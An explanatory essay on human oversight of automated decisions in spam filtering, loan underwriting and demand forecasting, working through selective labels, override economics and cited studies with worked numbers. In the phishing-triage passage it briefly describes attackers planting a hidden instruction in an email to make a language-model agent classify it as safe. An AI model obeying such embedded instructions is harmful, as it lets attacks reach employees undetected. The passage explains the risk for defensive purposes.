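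Users label only the errors they notice. Hardly anyone tells Gmail that an ordinary message is in the right folder, so Taylor and colleagues had to choose which unlabelled messages to treat as correctly classified. If they chose badly, a new spam campaign could enter the training data as wanted mail.

Suppose a new spam campaign gets 10,000 copies into inboxes, where 2,000 recipients report it and the other 8,000 delete or ignore it. If the training system assumes that unreported mail is wanted, it will label 80% of the copies as wanted. A model that fits these labels perfectly will give the next copy a spam probability of 20% and deliver it. Checking the model's calibration against the same labels won't reveal the error.

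The spam folder creates the opposite problem. Suppose Gmail sends 10,000 copies of a newsletter there, and every recipient would have liked to read it. If 5% of them look in the folder and half of those click "Not spam", Gmail gets 250 corrections. The other 9,750 copies keep their spam label. A model trained on these labels will give the newsletter a spam probability of 97.5%, and Gmail will continue to hide it.

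Taylor and colleagues mention several rules of thumb for choosing training messages, without giving details, and recommend semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Another possible remedy is to consider how unusual the report rate is. The 20% rate in the campaign above is 200 times the limit Google recommends to senders, which is strong evidence that all 10,000 copies were spam. A third is to count only people who regularly use the report button. If 2,500 of the recipients do, and they made all the reports, the report rate rises from 20% to 80%. But people who report a lot of mail may be less tolerant of newsletters than others.

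Sources disagree about how often people check the spam folder. Taylor and colleagues say that users rarely check it, and take this as a sign that the filter seldom catches wanted mail. This is weak evidence, since users who trusted a worse filter would check just as rarely. Taylor and colleagues also complain that the lack of checking deprives Google of corrections. Bursztein agrees that users rarely look, but Isacenkova and Balzarotti, in *Shades of Gray*, call it well known that most users check regularly.

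Their own data cover six months from August 2011 and come from a filter with about 10,000 active users across tens of organisations. The filter held 3.3 million messages from unfamiliar senders that were neither obvious spam nor clearly wanted. Users opened about 104,000 of them, or 3%, and approved about 42,000. They may have skimmed the subject lines of many more, so both accounts could be partly right if people look at the list fairly often but open few of the messages.

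This matters for Google's accuracy claims. In 2015, Google said that about 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam and that 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder, as eWeek reported. In *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Google's 2022 explanation, Kumaran says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. The two claims about missed spam are consistent if half of all mail is spam, because the inbox would then receive one spam message for every 1,000 wanted ones. Neither source explains how Google measured its figures. If the 0.05% came from "Not spam" clicks, and people rescued only 2.5% of misplaced mail, as in the newsletter example, the true figure would be 2%. To get a better estimate, people would need to check a random sample of the mail in their own spam folders.

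### Spammers as users

Google could make the spam folder easier to check by sorting it by spam score, with the lowest scores at the top. If someone has 200 messages there and two are wanted, those two will probably have some of the lowest scores. She might then find both on the first screen, and Google would get two more corrections.

Taylor and colleagues decided that sorting the spam folder by score would help spammers too much. A spammer can open a Gmail account and send it 20 versions of an advertisement. If all 20 land in an unsorted spam folder, he learns only that none of them worked. In a sorted folder he can see which version came closest to the inbox, change it in 20 new ways, and repeat until one gets through. Printing the score in each message's technical header would give him even more precise feedback.

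Spammers can also click the buttons. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using networks of hijacked accounts to mark incoming spam as "not spam", which let the servers that sent it keep sending for longer. If 300 real users report a message as spam and 500 hijacked accounts that received it mark it "not spam", a filter that only counts votes would classify the message as legitimate.

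Ramachandran and colleagues grouped accounts to find those that took part in such attacks. Their method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. A provider can then ignore votes from these accounts. The data show that the attack worked on a large scale, but they are 15 years old and don't show how common it is today.

### When recipients disagree

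In 2007 Google defined spam as anything the user doesn't want, so the same message can be spam for one person and not for another, which the examples so far have ignored. Isacenkova and Balzarotti cite an estimate that two-thirds of users like to receive unsolicited commercial email from senders they already know, while one-third consider it spam. Even a perfectly calibrated filter that treats everyone alike would be wrong about such a message for a third of users, and it could do better only by learning what each person wants.

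Isacenkova and Balzarotti also cite a 2012 estimate by Hotmail, then Microsoft's email service, that messages in the grey area between spam and wanted mail caused 75% of all spam reports. Google acknowledged in its 2022 filing that people report mail because they forgot that they had subscribed, because it comes too often, or because they are tidying their inbox. Spam reports therefore reflect both the recipients' preferences and facts about the senders, and the filter can't easily separate the two.

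The dispute over American political email shows how much this can matter. In 2022, researchers at North Carolina State University published a study of campaign email sent during the 2020 election to 34 new accounts at each of three email services. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) reports that Gmail was over 50% more likely to mark a Republican message as spam than a Democratic one. Outlook and Yahoo were more likely to mark Democratic messages as spam, by 20% and 14% respectively. The pattern largely held when the researchers compared emails of similar length, readability and format.

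Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission that Gmail's filtering amounted to an illegal contribution to Democrats. Google replied in its 2022 filing that the study hadn't examined the senders' IP addresses, domains or authentication, which are important signals in the filter. It also quoted the researchers' statement that they had no reason to think the services had created the differences deliberately. Comparing messages with similar text can't rule out that the campaigns collected addresses differently or that recipients reported their messages at different rates. The Commission dismissed the complaint in 2023, and a federal judge later dismissed a similar lawsuit, though he called it a close case, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

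The argument resumed in August 2025, when Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering might break consumer protection law. Google told Axios that its filter uses objective signals, such as whether people mark a message as spam, and applies them equally to every sender. Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025) reported that spam trackers blamed the sending practices of WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform. The Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*, an opinion piece critical of Gmail, repeats Krebs on Security's figure that emails with WinRed links hit spam traps about four times as often as those of ActBlue, the Democratic platform. Spam traps are addresses that nobody uses to sign up for mail, so this evidence doesn't depend on recipients'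 politics.

Even if Google is right that the filter follows users' reports, Republican mail could go to spam more often, and some supporters would miss messages they wanted. People would still have to judge how many such losses to accept, because better prediction can't settle that question.

In August 2026, Google announced a programme for political senders, starting on 8 September. Participants must register with an election authority, pass identity checks and keep their spam rate below 0.3% over 14 days, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (2026). Both that article and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) describe the programme as a way to bypass the filter. But in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, written for a company that sells campaign software, Cocito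 (2026) says that it neither bypasses the filter nor guarantees that emails will reach the inbox.

If the programme puts more political mail in inboxes, recipients' reports will matter more and be more informative, because the filter will no longer hide the mail from the people most likely to object. A committee that delivers a million messages in 14 days could receive almost 3,000 reports and stay within the limit. If only one annoyed recipient in ten reports the mail, almost 30,000 people would have been annoyed. But if a small committee delivers 10,000 messages, 31 opponents could push it over the limit by joining its mailing list and reporting one message each.

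### Quarantine and reported phishing

Companies can provide more human review than Gmail can offer the public. Google's *Manage quarantined messages* describes how an administrator can hold messages before delivery, then release or block each one. This is deferral, with the quarantine as the review band. One drawback is that it delays messages that may be urgent. Microsoft's *Manage quarantined messages and files as an admin* explains that employees can handle most of their own quarantined mail, depending on company policy, and that administrators can report false positives to Microsoft.

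An employee may be expecting an invoice from a new supplier, information that both the filter and the administrator lack. But she may also be worse than they are at recognising a fake invoice. Isacenkova and Balzarotti cite a finding that 70% of users rely only on the sender's name and the subject line. In their own data, messages sent through networks of hijacked computers got more views per campaign than newsletters or commercial offers did. About 1.5% of the messages that users checked had attachments, and 9% of those attachments were malicious, or about 135 for every 100,000 messages checked. A company therefore has reason to let employees release newsletters but not suspicious files.

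Once a phishing email reaches an inbox, catching it depends on someone reporting it. An analyst then examines the sender, links and attachments. If the email is malicious, she can remove other copies and block the site it links to. She also has to read the false alarms, which delays her response to real attacks, and in that time a colleague may enter a password on a fake login page.

Language models make it easy to write a different phishing message for each recipient, which weakens filters that look for many copies of similar text. Isacenkova and Balzarotti's method, for example, needed at least 30 messages with similar subject lines to recognise a campaign. Even in 2011, it had trouble with phishing and other scams sent in small batches from ordinary webmail accounts. A sender's poor reputation and links to known phishing sites become relatively more valuable signals, because varied wording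 doesn't hide them.

Security companies also sell language-model agents that sort employees' reports and close the ones that look harmless. An agent's overall accuracy is a poor measure of its usefulness. Suppose employees report 1,000 messages a day and 40 are phishing. An agent that recognises 95% of the phishing and 90% of the harmless mail sends 38 attacks and 96 false alarms to the analysts. It closes the other 866 reports, including two attacks. The analysts read 134 messages instead of 1,000, and the agent is right 90.2% of the time. A program that closed every report would be right 96% of the time but miss all 40 attacks.

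The company therefore needs to know how many attacks the agent misses and how much reading it saves. The number of missed attacks is hard to measure because of selective labels. If analysts checked a random 100 of the 866 closed reports each day, they would find a missed attack about once every four days, and would need months to estimate the miss rate with any precision. Attackers can also write text to mislead the agent, such as a hidden instruction to classify the message as safe, so the miss rate may rise even if it was low last month.

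## Credit scoring: letting a loan officer overrule the score

A loan applicant can't reverse a bank's mistaken refusal the way an email user can move a wanted message out of the spam folder. A loan officer who can overrule the model might catch some of these mistakes, but she may also add new ones, and lenders find it hard to tell which she does more often.

### From application to decision

Suppose the woman with the delivery business applies on her bank's website. From her income, debts and past repayments, the bank's model estimates a 12% chance of default. The bank automatically approves applicants below 5% and refuses those above 20%, so her file goes to an officer. If a bad loan again costs ten times as much as a lost good customer, the break-even risk is about 9%, so the recommendation is to refuse her. The officer phones her, learns that the lawsuit on her record is settled, and overrides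 the recommendation. If her score had been above 20%, no officer would have heard this explanation unless she had asked for a human review, which some laws entitle her to.

Some lenders make no automatic decisions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. A salesperson, called a customer officer, helps the applicant fill in a form. The company's model combines the form with over 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry, and produces a report that recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes and decides on all four.

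Loan officers alone made the company's lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and the model alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Then a regulatory cap on interest rates made it harder to charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults, and the model rejected so many applicants that the company's growth suffered. The company hired new officers and gave them the final decision.

### People against models

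*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and algorithmic underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms) in a randomised experiment on car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate, or about 93 defaults for every 100 among the same number of human-underwritten loans. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex loans the human underwriters' results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable.

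That result is awkward for a bank whose review band sends officers the harder applications. But Jansen and colleagues compared people against a machine, and an officer who can see the machine's recommendation has an easier task because she only needs to find its mistakes.

Loan officers are at a disadvantage partly because they can take in only a limited amount of data. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, used a machine learning model to identify useful hard information, meaning facts already recorded as data, such as account balances. Loan officers could process only a small part of this information and concentrated on conspicuous signals, such as a large jump in cash flow.

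Liu also found that officers used these signals as red flags to decide where to look for soft information. For example, an officer who notices a sudden deposit of 8,000 dollars might ask where it came from and learn that the applicant borrowed it from a cousin. A model can weigh the deposit against hundreds of other facts, but it usually has no way to find out the source of the money.

### Refused applicants and selective labels

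A bank learns what happens only to the loans it makes. This problem, known as selective labels, makes it harder to tell whether its officers' overrides help. Suppose officers review 1,000 applications, of which the model recommends approving 600 and refusing 400. The officers refuse 60 of the 600 and approve 100 of the 400.

| Model's recommendation | Officer's decision | Applicants | What the bank learns about repayment |
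|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 540 | Whether each borrower repaid |
| Refuse | Approve | 100 | Whether each borrower repaid |
| Approve | Refuse | 60 | Nothing |
| Refuse | Refuse | 300 | Nothing |

The bank can judge the 100 approvals by whether the borrowers repay. If 8 of them default, and each default loses 10 times the profit on a good loan, the bank loses 80 and earns 92, measured in units of that profit. The overrides would then leave it 12 units better off.

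The bank can't judge the 60 refusals. If 3 of those applicants would have defaulted, the officers saved the bank 30 but gave up 57, a net loss of 27. If 9 would have defaulted, they saved 90 and gave up 51, a net gain of 39. All the overrides together lost the bank 15 in the first case and earned it 51 in the second, but its records are the same in both. Even in the second case, the officers refused 51 people who would have repaid.

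Selective labels also distort the model that officers are supposed to correct. Suppose 100 people with a lawsuit on record apply, and officers approve only the 40 who can explain it. Two of the 40 default, or 5%. Of the other 60, 18 would have defaulted, so the true default rate for all 100 is 20%. A model trained on the bank's loans has data only on the 40, so it will give applicants with lawsuits a 5% risk. If the bank then automates its decisions, it will approve all 100.

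A bank can learn something about the missing cases by comparing strict officers with lenient ones, if it assigns files to them at random. Suppose a lenient officer approves 900 of her 1,000 applicants and 45 default, while a strict colleague approves 800 of his 1,000 and 30 default. The lenient officer's extra 100 approvals came with 15 extra defaults, or 15%. This exceeds the break-even risk of 9%, so her colleague was right to refuse such applicants. The calculation assumes the lenient officer would also have approved everyone her colleague approved. If the two disagree about who is risky, and not just about how much risk to take, the 15% doesn't describe any real group of applicants.

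A randomised trial lets a lender compare loan officers with the model without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender randomly assigns some applications to officers and others to the model, then adds up the profit from each group, counting every refused applicant as zero. But the totals don't show which overrides were mistakes, and they leave out the harm to good borrowers who went without a loan.

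### Knowledge that isn't in the data

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019, *Machine + Man*) ran a randomised trial with 428 lenders that already used a machine's scores. The lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. They belonged to Credit2B, a platform that pools payment records, financial statements and other data. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late, and the platform turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line.

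Half of the lenders, chosen at random, got an on-screen slider set to the recommended credit line, with instructions to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half got no slider but could still lend more or less than the machine recommended, so the trial compared more discretion with less. After the change, the size of lenders' departures from the recommendations grew 18% more in the slider group than in the other.

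Lenders with the slider moved credit between customers without expanding the total. They usually made a few large increases or many smaller cuts, since the average increase was much bigger than the average cut. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other lenders' customers. The payment record is better evidence than the later credit score, which is itself a prediction.

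All of the improvement came from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor a social media account. Costello and colleagues found no detectable difference among public companies or among private firms that were on social media. They had expected discretion to help with opaque borrowers, which economists have traditionally taken to include most small private firms. The result suggests that models can already extract much of what a lender used to learn through a personal relationship, as long as some information about the business is public.

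The trial was short, and trade credit differs from a bank loan because the lender also wants to sell goods. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. Still, the trial randomly assigned the lenders of nearly 500,000 customers, which makes it unusually good evidence that people can improve on a credit score, and that they do so for only some borrowers.

### What the overrides earned

Officers at the Zhejiang company had far more freedom than a slider gives. Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that the officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing the applicant in 61% of these cases. Officers also offered more generous terms than the model recommended.

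| Average terms | Model | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan (about 22,000 dollars) |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 17 months | 25 months |

To measure what the officers contributed, Chen and colleagues calculated the profit on each loan from the borrower's actual payments, then estimated what the profit would have been on the model's terms. In one example, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assumed the borrower would have drawn half as much with half the limit, which gives a profit of 3,491 yuan on the model's terms. The officer's contribution was the difference, 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

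In the December 2025 version of the paper, officers reduced profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent, but in the April 2026 version they raised it by 0.2%. Both versions use the same number of loans and the same average actual profit, 13,153 yuan, but the estimated profit on the model's terms fell from 13,377 yuan to 12,109.

The estimate fell because Chen and colleagues changed one assumption about the applicants the model would have refused. In December they assumed the company would have charged these borrowers the model's recommended interest rate, although they doubted borrowers would accept such high rates. In April they assumed the company would have lent the money at the previous month's average rate. The newer assumption is more realistic, but the reversal shows that the average deserves little confidence. Results for individual loans also varied widely around the average.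 Officers raised profit on 57% of loans, according to slides by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), also titled *The Value of Man in AI + Man*.

Both versions have a more serious problem, which Miao Liu, who wrote the 2022 study of loan officers, raised in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. They assume that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the model's. Suppose the model recommends refusal but lists a limit of 100,000 yuan, and the officer approves 200,000. The borrower draws it all and the company loses 100,000. The method counts a loss of about 50,000 for the model as well, so it attributes only half of the loss to the officer, even though the company would have lent nothing if it had followed the recommendation. Similarly, when an officer approves a good applicant whom the model recommended refusing, the method attributes part of the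 profit to the model.

Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the 15,513 loans that didn't default, where the assumption is safer. Most of their findings about when officers help or harm held up. But this check leaves out the 16% of loans that defaulted, where a bad override costs the most.

Officers' limits were 27% higher than the model's, but their estimated average profit was 9% higher. A company with plenty of money to lend might welcome the extra profit, but one with limited funds might earn more by lending smaller amounts to more people.

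### Soft information, pay and fatigue

Chen and colleagues had access to the comments officers wrote to justify their decisions. For example, officers wrote that a client's son was willing to share the interest payments, and that a client with a pending court case was the plaintiff. The researchers recorded which loans had such comments and the officer's circumstances at the time, and compared the officers' contributions to profit.

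The table gives the difference in contribution for each circumstance, in yuan per 100 yuan lent. Figures in parentheses aren't statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | +0.46 | (+0.20) | +0.79 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Long comment | +0.37 | (+0.26) | +0.48 |
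| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.27 | (+0.15) |
| Comment discusses business prospects | +0.22 | (+0.02) | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | (−0.31) |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals that day | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Customer officer works in a remote region | −0.60 | −0.88 | (−0.20) |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
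| Officer asks for documents the model has already processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer decides close to a public holiday | −0.39 | (−0.22) | −0.85 |
| Officer decides in the busiest hours | −0.23 | (0.00) | −0.60 |

Soft information was associated with better overrides, but personal ties and pressure to approve loans did more harm than any single kind of soft information did good. The company encouraged that pressure by basing officers' bonuses partly on the number of loans they approved and showing everyone's progress in real time on a large screen in their meeting room. An officer who was behind could catch up by approving a doubtful applicant, and any default would come months later.

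On 1 July 2024 the company began to give equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on her loans from the previous 12 months. The penalty for shared origins then shrank from 1.57 to 0.31 yuan, and comments about family support became more valuable. But officers who were behind their colleagues did even worse than before, and the busiest hours, which had made no difference, now cost 0.60 yuan. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers tired more because having to consider quality made their work more demanding.

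There was no comparison group of officers on the old terms, so other changes in July may also have affected the results. The sample also excludes loans that hadn't matured when the researchers collected their data, so it probably contains fewer long loans from the second half of the year. The new rule still didn't reward profit directly. An officer could do well on both measures by offering safe borrowers a lower interest rate than they were willing to pay.

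Liu argued that the data exaggerate the value of soft information because they cover only approved loans. An officer may refuse an applicant whose son offers to help but who otherwise makes a poor impression. That file then drops out of the data, so the remaining files that mention a helpful son are the convincing ones. By contrast, Liu thought the harm from personal ties and pressure might be larger than it appears, since the missing refusals probably came from the less lenient officers. He recommended that Chen and colleagues report how many applicants the model approved but officers refused. A share below 5% would worry him little, but at 20% to 30% he would want stronger caveats.

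Their own checks support this. When they assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the model's limit, as long as the limit allowed it, only two of the five kinds of soft information still had a detectable effect, while all three signs of ties or pressure did. The evidence that badly motivated officers do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that well-informed ones help.

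The explanations for the remaining effects are less certain. In December, Chen and colleagues treated borrowers with other loans as complex cases that strained officers' attention, but in April they treated the same cases as a sign of algorithm aversion, arguing that the model is better at them. The losses are consistent with either explanation. All 12 circumstances together, even with the month, the industry and the officer's identity, explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions.

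Lenders can also limit bias by changing how officers receive the machine's output. Chen, Dong and colleagues studied officers who treated local and non-local borrowers differently in *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*. Giving officers credit scores as advice made no detectable difference. When officers started from the algorithm's lending decision and could adjust it, the gap in how much the two groups could borrow against the same collateral shrank substantially. The officers made only modest adjustments.

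### Few overrides or many

A loan officer may have good reasons to override some of the model's refusals, but she will run out of them if she keeps going. Suppose the model recommends refusing 100 applicants, each with a predicted 20% chance of default. Ten can prove that their records contain an error, and 3% of such applicants default. Another 20 have a plausible explanation for their bad records, and 8% of them default. The officer has only a good feeling about 40 more, and 20% of them default. If each repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and each default loses it 10, approving the first ten earns 6.7 units, and adding the 20 raises the total to 9.1. If the officer also approves the 40, the bank loses 38.9 units overall.

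In a field experiment on loan applications, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025, *The Power of Disagreement*) had human evaluators work with an algorithm under four conditions: with limited or rich information about the applicant, and with or without the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those made by the people or the algorithm alone, a result called synergy. Disagreement between the evaluators and the algorithm had a nonlinear effect, so more of it didn't always help.

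Lu explained the result in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was already very accurate, and following it was usually sensible. Decisions improved because evaluators corrected its errors in a fairly small number of cases, but too many overrides made decisions worse.

Evaluators were best at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm if its reasons seemed to contradict its recommendation. For example, it might recommend refusing someone while listing a stable income and years of punctual repayment as its main reasons. Seeing the reasons didn't lead evaluators to override much more often, but it made their overrides more accurate. Wang and colleagues also found that when people simply had a different way of deciding from the algorithm, they disagreed with it more, but the combined decisions were no better.

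According to Lu, the evaluators reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. But the university's interview doesn't explain how the researchers knew that refused applicants would have repaid. They could know this if, for instance, the lender had approved some applicants regardless of the evaluators' decisions. Otherwise, selective labels would make the claim very hard to check.

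In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) describe a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much applicant data evaluators saw and whether the machine's recommendation came with an explanation. Evaluators added nothing to the machine's recommendations when they had only a large amount of data or only explanations. With both, they made better decisions and showed less gender bias.

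That makes sense if evaluators use the data to check the explanations. Suppose a machine recommends refusing an applicant because her income is irregular. An evaluator who sees only that reason can't tell whether it's sound, and one who sees 200 data fields without a reason doesn't know where to look. An evaluator with both can check her income and find that she is a teacher whose school doesn't pay her in summer. But Lu and Zhang took part in both experiments, so they aren't fully independent evidence that explanations help.

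### Why the results differ

A loan file can be difficult because it contains too much data to weigh, or because it contains hardly any. Models tend to do better than officers when there is a lot of data. That would explain why the car-loan underwriters did worst on complex loans, and why the Zhejiang officers contributed least when borrowers had several other debts. Discretion helped Costello's lenders when there was little public data about the customer. A bank that sends both kinds of difficult file to officers may lose as much on borrowers with long credit histories as it gains on new businesses. Officers may also have an advantage when conditions change after the model is trained, as they did for lending during the pandemic.

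Officers' goals matter too, because someone with useful knowledge may have a reason to ignore it. According to Chen and colleagues, human underwriters in the car-loan experiment tended to offer interest rates that were too low because they wanted to win the borrower's business. Costello and colleagues found that lenders with the slider took more credit risk on customers whom rivals also wanted to supply, but those lenders also received more orders later.

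This can benefit a supplier. Suppose it makes 2,000 dollars on an order if the customer pays and loses 8,000 if the customer doesn't. With a 5% risk of non-payment, one order is worth 1,500 on average. If more generous credit brings in two orders, each with an 8% risk, they are worth 2,400 together. A model trained only to predict late payment would account for the extra risk but not the extra sales. Costello and colleagues observed orders, which aren't the same as profit.

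The choice of outcome measure can also make overrides look better than they are. *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025) reports that Lu and Zhang used default rates to judge when people and machines worked best together. Officers can lower the default rate just by refusing more people. With the costs used earlier, a model that approves 800 applicants, of whom 40 default, has a default rate of 5% and earns the bank 360. If officers cut this to 500 applicants, of whom 20 default, the rate falls to 4% but the bank earns only 280. A fair comparison would either hold the number of approvals constant or measure profit across all applicants.

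The Zhejiang company, by contrast, brought officers back to approve more loans. It could also have done that by raising the risk threshold above which the model refused applicants. Chen and colleagues compared the officers with the model's existing recommendations, so their results don't show whether the company needed officers or just a higher threshold. To find out, the company could take applicants whose risk is slightly above the current threshold and randomly refuse some, automatically approve others and send the rest to officers. The officers would be worth employing if their decisions earned the company more, after salaries, than automatic refusal or approval.

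## Demand forecasting: adjusting the machine's number

Demand planners get much better feedback than lenders because sales figures arrive for every product, whether or not anyone changed the forecast. Researchers can therefore compare the machine's forecast, the planner's version and actual sales in tens of thousands of cases.

### Forecast value added

Suppose a company supplies pasta sauce to supermarkets. Each month, its software forecasts the sales of each product from that product's past sales. A common method is exponential smoothing, which moves the previous forecast part of the way towards the latest sales figure. If the previous forecast was 95 cases, the company sold 120, and the software closes a fifth of the gap, the new forecast is 95 + 0.2 × 25 = 100 cases.

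The software has no data about a promotion that a supermarket chain has planned for next month. The planner knows about it and raises the forecast to 150. Sales turn out to be 130. To judge her adjustment, the company can calculate its forecast value added, which is the machine's error minus the adjusted forecast's error:

(130 − 100) − (150 − 130) = 30 − 20 = 10 cases.

The adjustment was too large, but it still helped. Half the adjustment would have given a forecast of 125, an error of 5 and a value added of 25. In general, an adjustment in the right direction improves the forecast if it is less than twice as large as it should have been, while one in the wrong direction always makes the forecast worse.

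Doherty (2024) explains that companies can use the measure to evaluate each stage where people change the forecast. Suppose the planner first wrote 120, and the sales managers then persuaded her to write 150. Her first change reduced the error by 20 cases, but the change the sales managers wanted increased it by 10.

Forecast value added can be unfair to planners when stock runs out. If customers wanted 150 cases but the company had only 110 to sell, its records show sales of 110. A planner who correctly forecast demand of 150 then gets a forecast value added of −30. As with selective labels in lending, an earlier decision has limited what the company can observe.

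### What adjustments do to accuracy

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the four companies. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), a summary for practitioners, identifies the retailer as the exception.

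*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that the manufacturers' planners adjusted between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The retailer's planners adjusted 14% of weekly forecasts in one product group and 8% in another. They had less time for each forecast because four people were responsible for over 26,000 a week.

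The table shows errors as percentages of actual sales, before and after the planners' changes.

| Adjustments | Number | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after | In the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 51% |
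| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 21% |

Downward changes helped everywhere. The manufacturers' upward changes raised the mean error but lowered the median, which suggests that many helped a little and a few made the forecasts much worse.

Large changes were also more reliable than small ones. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the direction was right for 74% of the larger half of changes and 55% of the smaller half. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because large changes take some nerve, so planners make them only when they have good information. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job.

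The difference between upward and downward changes is real, but some published figures exaggerate it. Fildes and Goodwin say that adjustments lowered the manufacturers' mean error by 3.6 percentage points, and that a ban on upward changes would have raised this to over 20 points. The second figure appears to be an average over the downward changes alone. Based on the numbers in the table, the ban would have lowered the mean error by about 9 points across all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, still more than twice what the planners achieved.

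Percentage errors also penalise forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. If the forecast is 100 and sales are 50, the error is 100% of sales, but if the forecast is 50 and sales are 100, it is 50%. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, showed that many common error measures are unsuitable for judging adjustments to forecasts for individual products. The counts of adjustments in the wrong direction don't have this bias, and downward adjustments also do better on that measure.

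Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, covered more companies by pooling about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysing them in the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, particularly when they were large.

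Planners usually justify adjustments by saying they know something the software doesn't, as in a broken-leg case. The pooled study found only weak evidence that they made good use of such knowledge, but results varied between companies. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites a 2023 draft of the study for a range of 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets, apparently the share of products whose forecasts became more accurate. So a company can't tell from the overall average whether its own planners improve its forecasts.

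### Optimism, noise and targets

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the bad upward changes mainly to optimism. Planners hear about promotions from sales and marketing staff, who are enthusiastic about them. Fildes and colleagues found that 33% of the manufacturers' changes were in the wrong direction again in the next period, as were 43% of the upward ones. Such repeats would be rare if planners often looked too optimistic because they had expected a promotion's effect a month earlier than it came.

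Optimism is probably only part of the explanation, because people sometimes expect too little from promotions. Fahimnia and colleagues describe two studies with opposite results. Juan Trapero and colleagues found in a manufacturer's records that planners' adjustments for promotions were often too large. In experiments by Shari De Baets and Nigel Harvey, people forecast too little for promotions and too much for normal periods.

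Planners also react to random movements in sales. Suppose sales of the sauce jump from 100 cases to 140 for no lasting reason. Someone in the forecasting meeting suggests that shops are stocking up before a price rise, and the planner raises next month's forecast to 130. Sales then return to 100. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) lists a large error in the previous forecast among the things that prompt adjustments.

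But following the latest movement in sales sometimes helps. In the four-company data, planners' changes to the forecast improved accuracy most when they were in the same direction as that movement. These changes reduced the median error by 6 percentage points after a rise and 12 after a fall, while changes in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suggest that the event behind the planner's change had often already begun to affect sales.

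Even accurate information about a promotion can mislead people. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* describes two experiments in which people adjusted forecasts for promotions. They saw a statistical forecast, the average increase in sales from promotions, and further facts and comments. They misinterpreted the facts and comments, which also distracted them from the average. For example, a planner might know that promotions raise sales of a sauce by 40% on average, but forecast an 80% rise after reading that a celebrity liked the sauce.

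Some numbers labelled as forecasts are targets for how much stock to hold. Suppose each missed sale costs the company four times as much as each unsold case. The company should then hold enough stock to have an 80% chance of meeting all demand, which might mean 120 cases when the best forecast is 100. If the planner raises the forecast itself to 120, she mixes a prediction with a judgement about the cost of errors. The ordering software may then treat 120 as expected sales and add the 20 cases for safety a second time.

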